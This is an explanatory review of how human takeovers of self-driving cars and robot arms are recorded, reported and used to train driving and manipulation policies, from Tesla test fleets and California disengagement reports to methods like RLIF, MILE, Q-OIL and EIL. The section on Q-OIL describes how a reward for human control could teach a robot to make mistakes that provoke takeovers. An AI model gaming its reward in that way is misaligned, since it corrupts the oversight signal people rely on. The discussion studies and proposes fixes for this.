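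Combining the golden-manual and critical-intervention data gives examples of passing a cyclist properly and of stopping three feet away from one, but none of correcting a car that has just begun to drift toward the cyclist. Cruise's instruction adds those examples, though it can make the software look worse than it is, since each takeover might have been unnecessary.

An instructed threshold does have one advantage for training, because the company knows what it told each team and can store the instruction with every recording, whereas engineers usually have to estimate a person's own threshold from behavior. A takeover by a critical-intervention driver then means that a crash was close, and an hour without one means only that no crash was close. If engineers discard the label and pool the data, the policy can't distinguish that hour from an hour without a takeover by a driver who would have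 stopped the car at the first error.

The label would still be only approximate, because drivers don't always follow instructions in the same way. In a lawsuit reported in July 2026, Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's test fleet in Houston, alleged that little checking took place there. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* identifies his operators as part of the Rodeo team. According to Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing*, Medrano says he alone managed 38 operators across three shifts, although Tesla's own safety baseline was 15 per manager. His duties included auditing camera footage and riding along with drivers every week. These claims are unproven, and they concern staffing, not the timing of takeovers. If they are accurate, Tesla had little means of knowing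 whether the 38 operators applied the same threshold.

### Safety monitors in Austin and data labelers in Utah

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with safety monitors in the front passenger seats and other staff watching remotely. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, July 2025) reported a passenger's account of a monitor who had to stop the car at a railroad crossing as a train approached. The passenger said the car had not detected the train. Tesla has not published the instructions it gave these monitors, so this incident doesn't show whether they waited as the Rodeo drivers did.

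After test drivers and monitors, data labelers also decide what counts as a mistake. In May 2026, Reuters published interviews with nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. The labelers watched video from cars running FSD, marked examples of good and bad driving, and passed problems on to engineers. Two described clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had not recognized pedestrians in a crosswalk. Some could also see when Austin's remote monitors took control.

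Five of the former employees said that clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One recalled a car doing 60 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. Four said that managers often started new projects in response to news stories or social media posts about FSD's errors. A driver's takeover may therefore have little effect if nobody selects the clip for training. An error that no driver objected to may still become a team's project if a video of it spreads online. The people who choose the clips in effect apply their own threshold after the driver has applied theirs.

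In the Utah office where many of the labelers worked, two large screens showed how many miles FSD drove between interventions. One former employee told Reuters that the number went up and down with no consistent improvement. Such a figure is hard to interpret even inside the company, because it would rise if the software got better but also if drivers became more tolerant or supervisors told them to wait longer.

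The supervision in Austin has since changed. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported in August that the cars there appeared to be operating fully autonomously. In October, the US road safety agency was reviewing a petition about speeding near schools and put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). A car without a monitor can still record its driving, but a mile without a takeover no longer means that an overseer watched that driving and accepted it.

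The public evidence doesn't show whether FSD learned its level of caution from the Project Rodeo drivers, so their late takeovers can't yet be linked to the speeding that labelers described or to the petition about school zones. Tesla has not disclosed how it uses takeovers in FSD's training. It may train FSD to imitate what drivers do after taking over, penalize what the software did beforehand, or use takeovers only to find clips worth labeling. It also hasn't disclosed how much weight a test driver's takeover gets compared with a customer's, or whether the training data include the instruction that the test driver was following. Customers can also choose a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", and one former employee said that labelers regularly saw cars exceed speed limits by 20 to 30 miles per hour after Tesla introduced it. FSD's speeding could come from that setting, from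 the human driving it learned from, or from the engineers' priorities.

### Why California's takeover counts don't compare companies

Until recently, California required companies that tested autonomous vehicles on its roads to file an annual report of every "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For driverless vehicles, the second condition was a threat to the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Companies had to describe the causes and say whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement.

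The definition depends on what safe operation "requires", and companies can judge that differently. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for replacing the rule, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described it more broadly, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If a test driver takes over as soon as the car drifts slightly, the event clearly counts under the DMV's description, but a company could argue from the regulation's narrower wording that safety did not yet require a takeover.

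Even if every company read the rule the same way, each company's instructions to drivers would affect its disengagement count. In the example above, the software goes off track once every 100 miles and usually recovers. Drivers who take over immediately would produce a figure of 100 miles per disengagement, and drivers who wait until a crash is imminent would produce 2,000. Waiting would make the same software look 20 times better while exposing the public to more danger.

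The California DMV published its latest reports in February 2026, covering more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the department's announcement, states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog did compare them, in a press release about the robotaxi developer Nuro, and put Nuro at under 700 miles per disengagement, Waymo at nearly 20,000 and Zoox at 60,000. Different instructions to test drivers could easily produce the threefold gap between Zoox and Waymo. They are less likely to explain the whole gap between Zoox and Nuro, which is more than 85-fold, but the companies' routes and reporting practices may also differ.

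Companies made the same complaint years ago. Claims Journal (2020) quoted Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, calling it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. He said this even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had improved by 134% in 2019.

The reports also leave out most of the relevant FSD takeovers. They exclude systems below Level 3 on the standard scale of driving automation, and FSD is below Level 3 because a person must supervise the car at all times. Companies also don't have to report driving under a deployment permit, which they need for commercial service.

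In April 2026 California adopted new rules, which take effect in stages. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking among the new measures. A test driver's takeover now counts as a system failure only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The proposed rules defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 meters per second, with deceleration above 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

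A fixed physical cutoff doesn't depend on how nervous a driver is, so it should allow fairer comparisons. Instructions still have some effect, because a driver who takes over early can slow down gently and avoid the hard braking that would have counted.

### A driving policy trained on 11,162 takeovers

Other developers have published how they train on takeovers from real roads. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) started with a model that was already driving production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai under human supervision. Ten times a second, the model generated 32 paths for the next six seconds, ranked them and started to follow the highest-ranked one. Whenever a driver or safety tester took over, the car saved the 30 seconds before and after. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeovers. About 36% concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, so many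 of the drivers were probably not reacting to danger.

The simplest approach is to train the policy to imitate the recording. If the recording begins a few seconds before a takeover, the policy learns to repeat the software's mistake before making the human's correction, which may come late. Zhu and colleagues have measured in a simulator how late takeovers affect learning. Some takeovers were also unnecessary, and copying those can teach the policy to abandon a good plan.

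Ren and colleagues tried to repair the recordings before training on them:

1. They moved each human correction earlier by between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, in steps of half a second. To these candidate paths they added the model's own 32 proposals and three randomly altered copies of each.
2. They trained a second network to score the candidates. It learned to prefer paths close to the recorded driving. For the six seconds before a takeover, it gave that preference only a tenth of the usual weight and also learned to score the recorded path lower than the alternatives.
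3. Within those six seconds, the best candidate replaced the recorded path if its score was higher by more than 0.1. This happened for about 34% of the paths they checked.
4. They retrained the parts of the driving model that propose and choose paths, using the repaired recordings.

They tested the results in simulated scenes, which they reconstructed from takeovers that they had kept out of training. A run succeeded if it passed automated checks, mainly for collisions with road users, obstacles and curbs. The table gives the success rates in percent:

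| Scene | Original model | Direct imitation | Repaired recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94 | 84.90 | 92.65 |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40 | 78.95 | 82.46 |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 40.82 | 38.78 | 51.02 |
| Junctions | 67.72 | 74.07 | 77.25 |
| Left turns across traffic | 42.55 | 63.83 | 72.34 |
| All 587 scenes | 70.87 | 75.30 | 81.60 |

The original model succeeded in 416 scenes, direct imitation in 442 and the new method in 479. Imperfect takeovers were therefore useful even without repair, but repairing them more than doubled the gain. Direct imitation did worse than the original model by about five scenes when another vehicle cut in and by about one when the car had to pass an obstacle. These differences are too small to show that imitation did harm.

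Timing seems to have mattered a lot. When Ren and colleagues moved corrections only half a second earlier, the success rate was 75.25%. Adding shifts of 1 and 1.5 seconds raised it to 75.93%, and adding 2 and 2.5 seconds raised it to 81.48%. Many drivers may have taken over about two seconds too late, although these figures come from one comparison and the longer shifts also gave the scorer more paths to choose from.

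Other methods make different assumptions about what a takeover means. *TakeAD* (2025) combines DAgger with a training stage that aligns the policy with an expert's preferences in situations where the expert took over. Ren and colleagues tried a similar approach, training their scorer on pairs in which the recorded takeover path was treated as the better one. The success rate was 76.31%, compared with 81.39% for their own method on the same scenes. *DRARL* (2025) handles unnecessary takeovers by looking for a cause in each robotaxi record. If it finds none that involves the driving policy, it does not change the policy.

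The Ren study pools data from customers and safety testers, and its method doesn't model who took over or what instructions they had. The resulting policy can still be less permissive than those people, because moving their corrections earlier can make it react sooner than any of them did. In one test scene with a pedestrian, the retrained model braked earlier than the original and at about 3.8 meters per second squared instead of 2.5. Moving corrections earlier could also help with Bernal's late braking at the white line. At 25 miles per hour, braking one second earlier means starting 11 meters before the line, just enough to stop in time.

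The tests don't show whether the policy has become too cautious, since the checks Ren and colleagues describe do not cover needless braking. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, and the comparison included no trial on real roads.

Moving corrections earlier also doesn't fix mistakes that the driver never corrected. Outside the six seconds before a takeover, the method trains the policy to copy the recorded driving, including the software's own. If a driver lets the car run a red light and takes over 20 seconds later for another reason, the policy trains on running the red light as an example of good driving.

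## Eight people correcting a robot arm, and models of when a person takes over

Ren and colleagues repaired drivers' takeovers without modeling why a driver acted at one moment and not two seconds earlier. Other researchers have expressed that decision as a formula. This lets a training method also learn from the moments when a person doesn't intervene, because they imply that things had not yet become bad enough for that person to act. If the formula included a separate threshold for each overseer, the method could distinguish a cautious person's inaction from a permissive person's.

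### Four models of the decision

Most of these models use value, the total future reward a robot can expect. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of the situation if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. If the only reward is 1 for finishing the task, and it counts for slightly less with each step of delay, V is close to 1 when the robot has nearly finished and close to 0 when it has a long way to go.

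Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, model a person who compares the robot's current action with their own. The person takes over with probability β, which is close to 1 (0.95, for example), when

Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's action) > δ

A smaller δ describes a more cautious overseer. The training method relies on the timing of takeovers and doesn't need the corrections to be good. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to avoid takeovers. The policy therefore learns to stay out of situations that require last-moment braking, rather than copying the driver's braking. On average, the method did two to three times as well as the best variant of DAgger.

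Because there is no other reward, the overseers alone define what counts as a mistake. On the merged record of overseers A and B from the first section, the average penalties would follow the pooled takeover rates, so a policy that had reached danger 2 would again gain nothing by turning back before danger 5.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, add the person's expectations. People usually have to decide before they see the robot's next action, so they rely on a mental model of what it will do. The chance of a takeover is

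Φ(Q(s, person's action) − expected Q(s, robot's action) − c)

The expectation comes from the mental model, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to 50%. If a robot arm is moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter, the person's own action might be worth 3, while they expect the robot's to be worth 1. With c at 1, the chance of a takeover is Φ(1), or 84%. A plastic jar leaves less to lose, so the gap in value might be only 0.5. With c still 1, the chance is then Φ(−0.5), or 31%.

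In this model, an overseer may step in early because taking over takes them little effort or because they expect the robot to do badly. The novices in the tunnel study probably intervened early for the second reason. Researchers can't always tell the two reasons apart from takeovers alone, because someone who undervalues the robot's actions by 1 in every situation behaves exactly like someone whose c is lower by 1. To distinguish them, researchers could ask people to predict the robot's next move.

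Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid estimating values directly by assuming that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities, so a network that predicts the person's actions also supplies the values. A second network represents the mental model. Training fits both networks to when the person took over and what they did, so steps without a takeover also affect the policy.

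AIM, a method from Cai and colleagues, learns its stand-in for the human's rule without a formula for value. They train a network to score the human's recorded actions −1, and to score the robot's action in the same situation +1 if it differs from the human's by more than a cutoff. Further training passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the robot can ask for help before it makes the mistake. The robot asks when its action scores higher than 95% of the actions in its past experience. A cautious overseer and a permissive one would therefore get requests at roughly the same rate, though perhaps in different places. In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert involvement, AIM succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger.

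The newest model depends on recent history. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, set the chance of a takeover at step t to α if

V(s at step t) − V(s at step t − k) < δ

and to a lower number, β, otherwise. Here δ is the smallest change in value over the last k steps that the person will tolerate. Suppose each of a robot's actions is worse than the person's by 0.02 and lowers the value of the situation by as much. An overseer who follows the RLIF rule with δ = 0.05 never takes over, because no single action is bad enough. Over nine steps, however, the value falls by 0.18, and an overseer who responds to progress may well step in. Zhu and colleagues' limit on accumulated error rests on a similar idea.

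All four models have parameters that could differ between overseers:

| Model | A takeover is likely when | What could differ between people | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF, Luo and colleagues | The robot's action is worse than the person's by more than δ | δ and β | Chosen for simulated experts |
| MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık | The person expects the robot to do much worse than they would | c and the mental model | c chosen by hand, mental model learned from takeovers |
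| AIM, Cai and colleagues | The robot's action differs a lot from the human's | The learned score and the share of steps that trigger a request | Score learned from one kind of simulated expert, share fixed at 5% |
| Progress model, Teegavarapu and colleagues | Value has risen too little, or fallen, over k steps | k, δ, α and β | One setting for everybody |

None of these papers reports a separate threshold for each person. Korkmaz and Bıyık came closest, in a study where 10 people supervised a real robot arm that had to put a block through a matching hole. Each participant's own takeovers retrained the robot, so the method learned a mental model from one person at a time, but they did not estimate c, and their published results are averages. People intervened around 30–40% of the time, according to the preprint of their paper, *MILE* (2025). The model predicted these takeovers better than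 a neural network trained on the earlier rounds did. Guo and colleagues fitted separate models to groups of web-agent users with similar habits, rather than to individuals.

### What the eight people did

Teegavarapu and colleagues recruited eight people familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks that involved lifting, placing or assembling objects. They watched two camera views and could take over with a 3D mouse while the arm learned by HIL-SERL, an earlier reinforcement learning method that adds people's corrections to the robot's own experience. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps of experience), including about 40,000 under human control.

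The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge the takeovers. The relative value of the robot's latest action was almost the same whether or not a person took over, which is evidence against the RLIF rule. For each participant and each task, the robot had made less progress in the steps before a takeover than at other times.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) also found that takeovers depend on the robot's path so far as well as its current state. The cues Jiang and colleagues reported from the tunnel study are consistent with this finding, and in their later outdoor test people also reacted to the robot slowing down.

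The participants in the arm study stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions, as with Tesla's test drivers.

The fitted model also doesn't quite match the description of people who intervene when progress stalls. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried every k from 1 to 32 and values of δ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the best fit was k = 9 and δ = −0.158. Because δ is negative, a robot that stands still doesn't meet the condition, since its value V hasn't fallen. In these tasks V is roughly 0.99 to the power of the number of steps still needed, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.54 within nine steps means the goal has gone from about 35 steps away to about 61. That seems more like dropping an object than hesitating. In the runs they plotted, people took over after both plateaus and drops,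 but the fitted threshold detects only the drops.

The model is a modest predictor of individual takeovers. The table shows how three models did on recorded human data:

| Model | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's action is much worse than the expert's | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress over nine steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |

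Progress was the best predictor of the three, but it still gave nearly five false alarms for each takeover it caught. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning data and the test data as held out, so the two may overlap. In their simulations, α was 0.599 and β was 0.377, so a takeover was only about 1.6 times as likely after a loss of progress as at other times.

Some of the errors may come from fitting one threshold to eight people. If one participant tolerated a fall of 0.05 and another tolerated a fall of 0.3, a shared threshold of −0.158 would miss many of the first person's takeovers and predict many takeovers that the second person never made. Each participant supplied about 25,000 transitions, which is probably enough to estimate their own δ roughly. Teegavarapu and colleagues wanted a model that would carry over to new tasks, so they fitted one set of parameters to everyone.

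The participants' corrections were often poor. Judged by the expert policy's values, the human's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The paper plots each participant's results but gives figures only for this range. Unlike the tunnel supervisors, these people didn't all watch the same behavior, because each robot learned from its own overseer. Someone whose robot had already become good would find it harder to improve on its actions.

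The researchers also divided the number of steps the task would still need after a person's action by the number it would need after the best possible action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for takeovers and 1.91 for demonstrations from the start of a task, and every participant did worse in takeovers than in demonstrations. The average exaggerates small errors near the goal, where one wasted step can double the ratio. In 30.1% of takeovers, the person left the robot further from finishing the task than it was before the takeover. People often take over when the robot is in an awkward position, which may explain part of the gap between takeovers and demonstrations.

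Some corrections differed from the robot's eventual solution but weren't wrong. The trained policies and the people both succeeded in roughly 70–80% of attempts, sometimes in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. An overseer who can't see the robot's plan may interrupt a workable approach to impose another.

### Rewarding a correction but not the mistake before it

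These findings led Teegavarapu and colleagues to use corrections as hints about where to explore. Their training method, Q-OIL, gives a small bonus for each step under human control, on top of the reward for finishing the task.

It is difficult to stop the bonus for human control from spreading to earlier steps. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a network called a critic estimates the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the slightly discounted value of what comes next. A reward at the end of the task therefore raises the value of the steps that led to it. A bonus for human control would likewise raise the value of the steps that led to a takeover, which are usually the robot's mistakes.

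In the simulated tasks, the bonus was 0.025 and each step of delay reduced a reward by 1%. A takeover lasting 20 steps therefore earns bonuses worth about 0.46. The mistake just before it could be credited with about 0.45, nearly half the reward for finishing the task, and the robot would learn to make mistakes that lead to takeovers.

Q-OIL therefore uses two critics:

- The task critic's target is the task reward plus the discounted task-critic value of the next step.
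- The optimistic critic's target is the task reward plus any bonus plus the discounted task-critic value of the next step.

The policy is trained mainly to choose actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and less strongly to imitate the human's actions. Both critics take the value of the next step from the task critic, which never includes a bonus, so the corrective action gets a bonus but the mistake before it doesn't. When the researchers tried a single critic on a 20-by-20 grid, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck on its way to the goal.

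An overseer's threshold should have a less lasting effect in Q-OIL than in RLIF. As the robot improves, takeovers and bonuses become rarer, and the reward for finishing the task increasingly determines the policy's behavior. Suppose an overseer keeps stepping in because the arm passes too close to someone's hand, and the task reward covers only finishing. RLIF would penalize the approach to the hand. Q-OIL would at first encourage the safer path, but the trained policy might keep little of that caution.

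To test the method with real users, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two of the simulated tasks, for 48 runs in all. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the others. HG-DAgger had some success, while HIL-SERL and RLIF didn't learn the tasks within the allotted steps.

One person then supervised a real arm on three tasks. Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than the alternatives', and it needed almost 30% less human effort. On a two-armed robot that had to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, Q-OIL completed 50% of 30 attempts, and the same method without the bonus completed none. On a pouring task, the rates were 70% and 30%, but each method had only 10 attempts, so the gap could easily be luck.

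### How much the matching ranking proves

Teegavarapu and colleagues also claim that their progress model is a good substitute for real people when comparing training methods. They ranked the same six methods by final success, first with the four real users and then with simulated overseers that followed the progress model. The two rankings were identical (a Spearman correlation of 1.0). Simulated overseers that acted at random or followed the RLIF rule produced different rankings.

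Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be chance. But three of the six are closely related: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, and Q-OIL without its bonus. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed with real users, so small differences probably decided which came last. If those two had swapped places in one ranking, the correlation would have been 0.94.

The ranking with real users also comes from eight runs per method. The progress model had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it on people who used the same kind of interface for tasks that included the two in the comparison. They also chose simulated corrections that were about as successful as real ones. A stronger test would fix the model first and then use it to predict how new methods would rank with new users. Matching the ranking is weak evidence that the model describes any one person well, since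 a simulated overseer can put the methods in the right order while taking over at the wrong moments.

The evidence is stronger that the choice of simulated overseer changes which methods look best. HIL-SERL did better with overseers who acted at random, and HG-DAgger did better with those who followed the RLIF rule. This matters for much of the earlier evidence, because researchers often test a method on simulated people who behave as the method assumes, which shows that the method works if that assumption is right. Luo and colleagues used the RLIF rule to decide when many of their simulated experts took over, and Korkmaz and Bıyık used the MILE formula. Most of Q-OIL's simulations use the progress model.

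### One operator and a written procedure

Researchers can reduce the differences between human overseers by using only one. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, including inserting a USB plug and hanging a decorative knot on a hook. For each of five tasks, the same operator supervised every method they compared. In the other three, one operator did all the online training. They say they did this for consistency in both cases.

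They also wrote a procedure for when to intervene, because timing had a large effect on learning. When operators corrected every small mistake, the robot came to rely on them. The procedure has four steps:

1. For the first three to five attempts, the operator takes over completely and finishes the task.
2. If the robot later goes badly off course, the operator leaves it alone until time runs out.
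3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, the operator intervenes on the next attempt at the point where the error begins.
4. After five failures in a row, the operator demonstrates the whole task again.

Under these rules, a takeover depends mainly on earlier attempts. The same error gets no response the first time and an early correction the third time. None of the four models above would predict this, because each uses only the current attempt. A method that treats silence as approval would also count the first serious errors as approved, since the operator deliberately stays silent during them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that operators can't follow the procedure strictly, so an operator's own judgment still affects the record.

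Using one operator makes a comparison fairer. If a cautious person supervised one method and a permissive person another, nobody could tell whether the method or the supervision explained the result. But an experiment with one operator can't show whether the winning method would still win with somebody else. The procedure may also favor reinforcement learning over imitation methods such as HG-DAgger, because it gives the robot long periods to explore alone, which leaves fewer corrections to copy.

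Consistency matters particularly for Zhao and colleagues' method, SiLRI, which measures how much human actions vary in each situation. The policy has to stay close to the average human action where the actions vary little, and can follow its own estimates of value where they vary a lot. One operator's actions vary mostly because of uncertainty or lack of skill, but variation across several operators would also reflect disagreement between people who are each sure of what they are doing.

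That might help when overseers prefer different solutions. Suppose half of the recorded actions are −1 (steer left) and half are +1 (steer right), with no variation in the other directions of movement. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. SiLRI's penalty applies only when the squared distance from the average exceeds the standard deviation plus 0.1 (here, 1.1), so the policy could steer fully left or right without a penalty. It could avoid the useless middle course, but would then depend on its value estimates to choose a side.

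With its consistent supervision, SiLRI reached 100% success on the knot task after an hour, while HG-DAgger dropped to 40% as it took in more clumsy corrections.

Zhao and colleagues compared two operators on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to finish and the unskilled one 125. Each trained a separate policy, so their data were not pooled. Late in training, SiLRI's average success was about 74%. HG-DAgger's was 63%, with the lower end of its range at 40%. Each operator had only one training process, so differences between them could reflect chance rather than skill.

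### Simulated experts and students

In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tried to make training less dependent on people's timing and skill. In their method, AGSA, a gating network decides when to give the person control. The person says whether the request was justified, controls the robot for a few steps, and says whether this went better than their previous turn. The gating network learns from both judgments. The policy gets a reward of −1 for the step before each handover, as in RLIF, and doesn't imitate the person.

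To vary skill, they used simulated experts at three levels. These are the average scores on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot:

| Skill of the simulated expert | DAgger | RLIF | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.2 | 20.5 | 83.0 |
| Medium | 31.5 | 15.8 | 88.6 |
| High | 52.7 | 12.2 | 89.7 |

DAgger's results depended heavily on the expert's skill, as one would expect of a method that copies the expert, while AGSA's hardly changed. RLIF did badly here at every skill level, although it nearly matched AGSA on another simulated robot, Hopper. Xue and colleagues computed the simulated experts' preferences from the task's true reward, so even the least skilled expert always knew which of two attempts was better. A real novice may drive badly and also misjudge which attempt is better.

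They also tested AGSA with students in a driving simulator and added random delays to make control harder. The trained policy succeeded in 40% of tests and needed 7,900 steps of human involvement, compared with 19% and 20,000 steps for RLIF. The students rated their anxiety at 2.0 out of 5 with AGSA and 4.3 with RLIF. All had little or no experience with the simulator, so this experiment doesn't show how results vary with human skill. AGSA assumes one person and one robot. With several people, the gating network would learn from a mixture of their views on when a request is justified.

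The outdoor test of the exploring robot offers a little evidence about real differences in skill. Jiang and colleagues scored how helpful each participant's interventions were, and the scores averaged 0.65 with a spread of 0.08. The robot's predictions averaged 0.63 with a spread of 0.07. The averages and spreads are close, but this doesn't show that the robot could tell which participants were more helpful.

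Another way to avoid differences between overseers is to have software do most of the intervening. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned scheduler to switch a robot arm between the policy in training and two automatic helpers. One helper steers the arm back toward a successful demonstration, and the other follows a programmed plan. At intervals the scheduler has to let the policy act alone, so that it doesn't keep switching to the helpers when the policy no longer needs them. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, and average success rose from 83.7% to 89.7%.

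People can still take over for safety, but the scheduler now makes most decisions about when to intervene. It is penalized for each call to a helper and for letting any controller run for a long time. The designers choose the size of these penalties. They have much the same effect as the effort c in MILE, since a higher penalty means the robot must be doing worse before it gets help.

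## Late takeovers in a driving simulator, and a cost function that allows for thresholds

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Learning from Interventions*, treats a lack of intervention as approval and the moments just before a takeover as bad. These assumptions suit a single attentive expert who takes over promptly, but they cause problems when overseers differ or react late. Zhu and colleagues have since developed a method in which overseers report how late they were.

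### Good steps, bad steps and corrections

Spencer and colleagues assume that the expert finds some combinations of situation and action good enough. The expert stays silent as long as the robot keeps to these, and takes over as soon as it doesn't. EIL learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s. A higher score is worse, and the policy picks the action with the lowest one. A cutoff, B, separates good from bad. The record contains three kinds of step, and each has its own penalty in training:

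- Steps well before a takeover should score below B. The penalty is max(0, Q − B).
- The last steps before a takeover should score above B. The penalty is max(0, B − Q).
- In steps under expert control, the expert's action should score lower than any alternative. The penalty adds up max(0, Q of the expert's action − Q of the alternative) over all the alternatives.

They tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short maneuvers, each planned 15 steps (about three meters) ahead, so they marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad. The expert's reaction time mattered less in choosing that number, because people usually react in much less time than 15 steps take.

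With a human expert supervising a sharp right turn, EIL needed 311 steps of expert control before the car consistently avoided collisions, while HG-DAgger, which learns only from the expert's actions, needed 223. But the HG-DAgger car weaved, and its steering was about 60% jerkier than the EIL car's. Most of HG-DAgger's training data came from recoveries, which tend to be abrupt.

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer et al., 2021), a longer version of the paper, gives a simple example of what can go wrong when a policy learns only from recoveries. A robot can go left or right, and going left always leads to a state where the expert takes over. HG-DAgger learns what to do in that state. A policy that goes left every time and then copies the recovery perfectly has no training error, so training doesn't correct its choice to go left. EIL penalizes going left because a takeover follows.

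They also varied how strict a simulated expert was, and found that a moderate threshold worked best. A very strict expert had to supply more actions and prevented mistakes the car could have learned from, while a very lenient one hardly taught it anything. Another experiment used a simulated racetrack and an expert that scored similar-looking situations very differently. EIL and HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving.

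None of these experiments mixed experts with different thresholds. Spencer and colleagues left that to future work. In a published review of their conference paper, one reviewer warned that the right number of steps to mark as bad may differ between experts.

That matters in the example of overseers A and B, where A takes over at danger 2 and B at danger 6. Suppose EIL marks the last three danger levels of each run as bad, including the level where the takeover happens. Levels 0 to 2 are then bad in A's runs, while in B's runs levels 0 to 3 are good and levels 4 to 6 are bad. In the pooled data, levels 0 to 2 are bad half the time, level 3 is never bad, and levels 4 to 6 are always bad. The longer window correctly marks levels 4 and 5 as bad, but it also makes danger 3 look safer than danger 0.

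### How late people take over

A fixed window also assumes that people are about equally late every time. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) measured how late people took over in a driving simulator. The automation steered the car around a bend until, without warning, a constant steering error made it drift toward the edge of the road. Participants had to notice the drift and take over.

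A smaller steering error left more time before the car went off the road. Each extra second available added about 0.36 seconds to drivers' safety margin. It would have added a full second if they always took the same time to react, and nothing if they always waited until the same margin remained. According to the fitted model, drivers took over after about 1.6 seconds when they had 3 seconds before leaving the road, and after about 3.5 seconds when they had 6. Mole and colleagues suggest that people respond to accumulated error, so that a small error over a long time has the same effect as a large error over a short time.

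About 61% of the variation in safety margins came from individual drivers responding differently across trials, and only about 35% came from differences between drivers. The sample was small, so these shares are approximate. They suggest that recording who supervised each run would solve only part of the problem with real people, although it solves all of it in the example of A and B. A label on each takeover could capture more of the variation.

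Distraction and trust can both make people slower to react. In the same experiment, listening for particular letters while supervising reduced the safety margin by about 0.1 seconds. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed reports from test drivers in California and found that reaction times rose as the drivers covered more miles in autonomous mode, which they attribute to growing trust. They measured from the moment the car alerted the driver, so their average of 0.83 seconds leaves out the time it takes to notice a problem unaided.

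Supervising automation may itself slow people's reactions. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes an earlier experiment in which a sudden crosswind pushed cars out of their lane. Drivers supervising automation took an average of 1.27 seconds to steer back, compared with 0.69 seconds for those already steering.

### Asking the overseer how late the takeover was

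Zhu and colleagues call their method Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI). They assume that each action has a cost, c*, in the overseer's mind. The overseer adds up the costs of the last w steps and takes over at step t when

c*(s, a at step t − w) + … + c*(s, a at step t) > α

Here α is the intervention threshold, and an overseer takes over once the total cost exceeds it. Suppose a car is drifting and each step adds a cost of 0.2. An overseer with α = 1 takes over on the sixth step, when the total reaches 1.2, and one with α = 3 waits until the sixteenth. Both take over immediately if a single step adds a cost of 4. This model adds up the errors themselves, whereas the progress model of Teegavarapu and colleagues measures how far the robot has fallen behind.

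The method doesn't require anyone to know the true costs, but it does need an estimate of α. Overseers start with a low target threshold, so they should react to small mistakes. The researchers retrain the policy after each run. After a set number of takeovers, they raise the target to imitate a person who comes to trust the policy and pays less attention.

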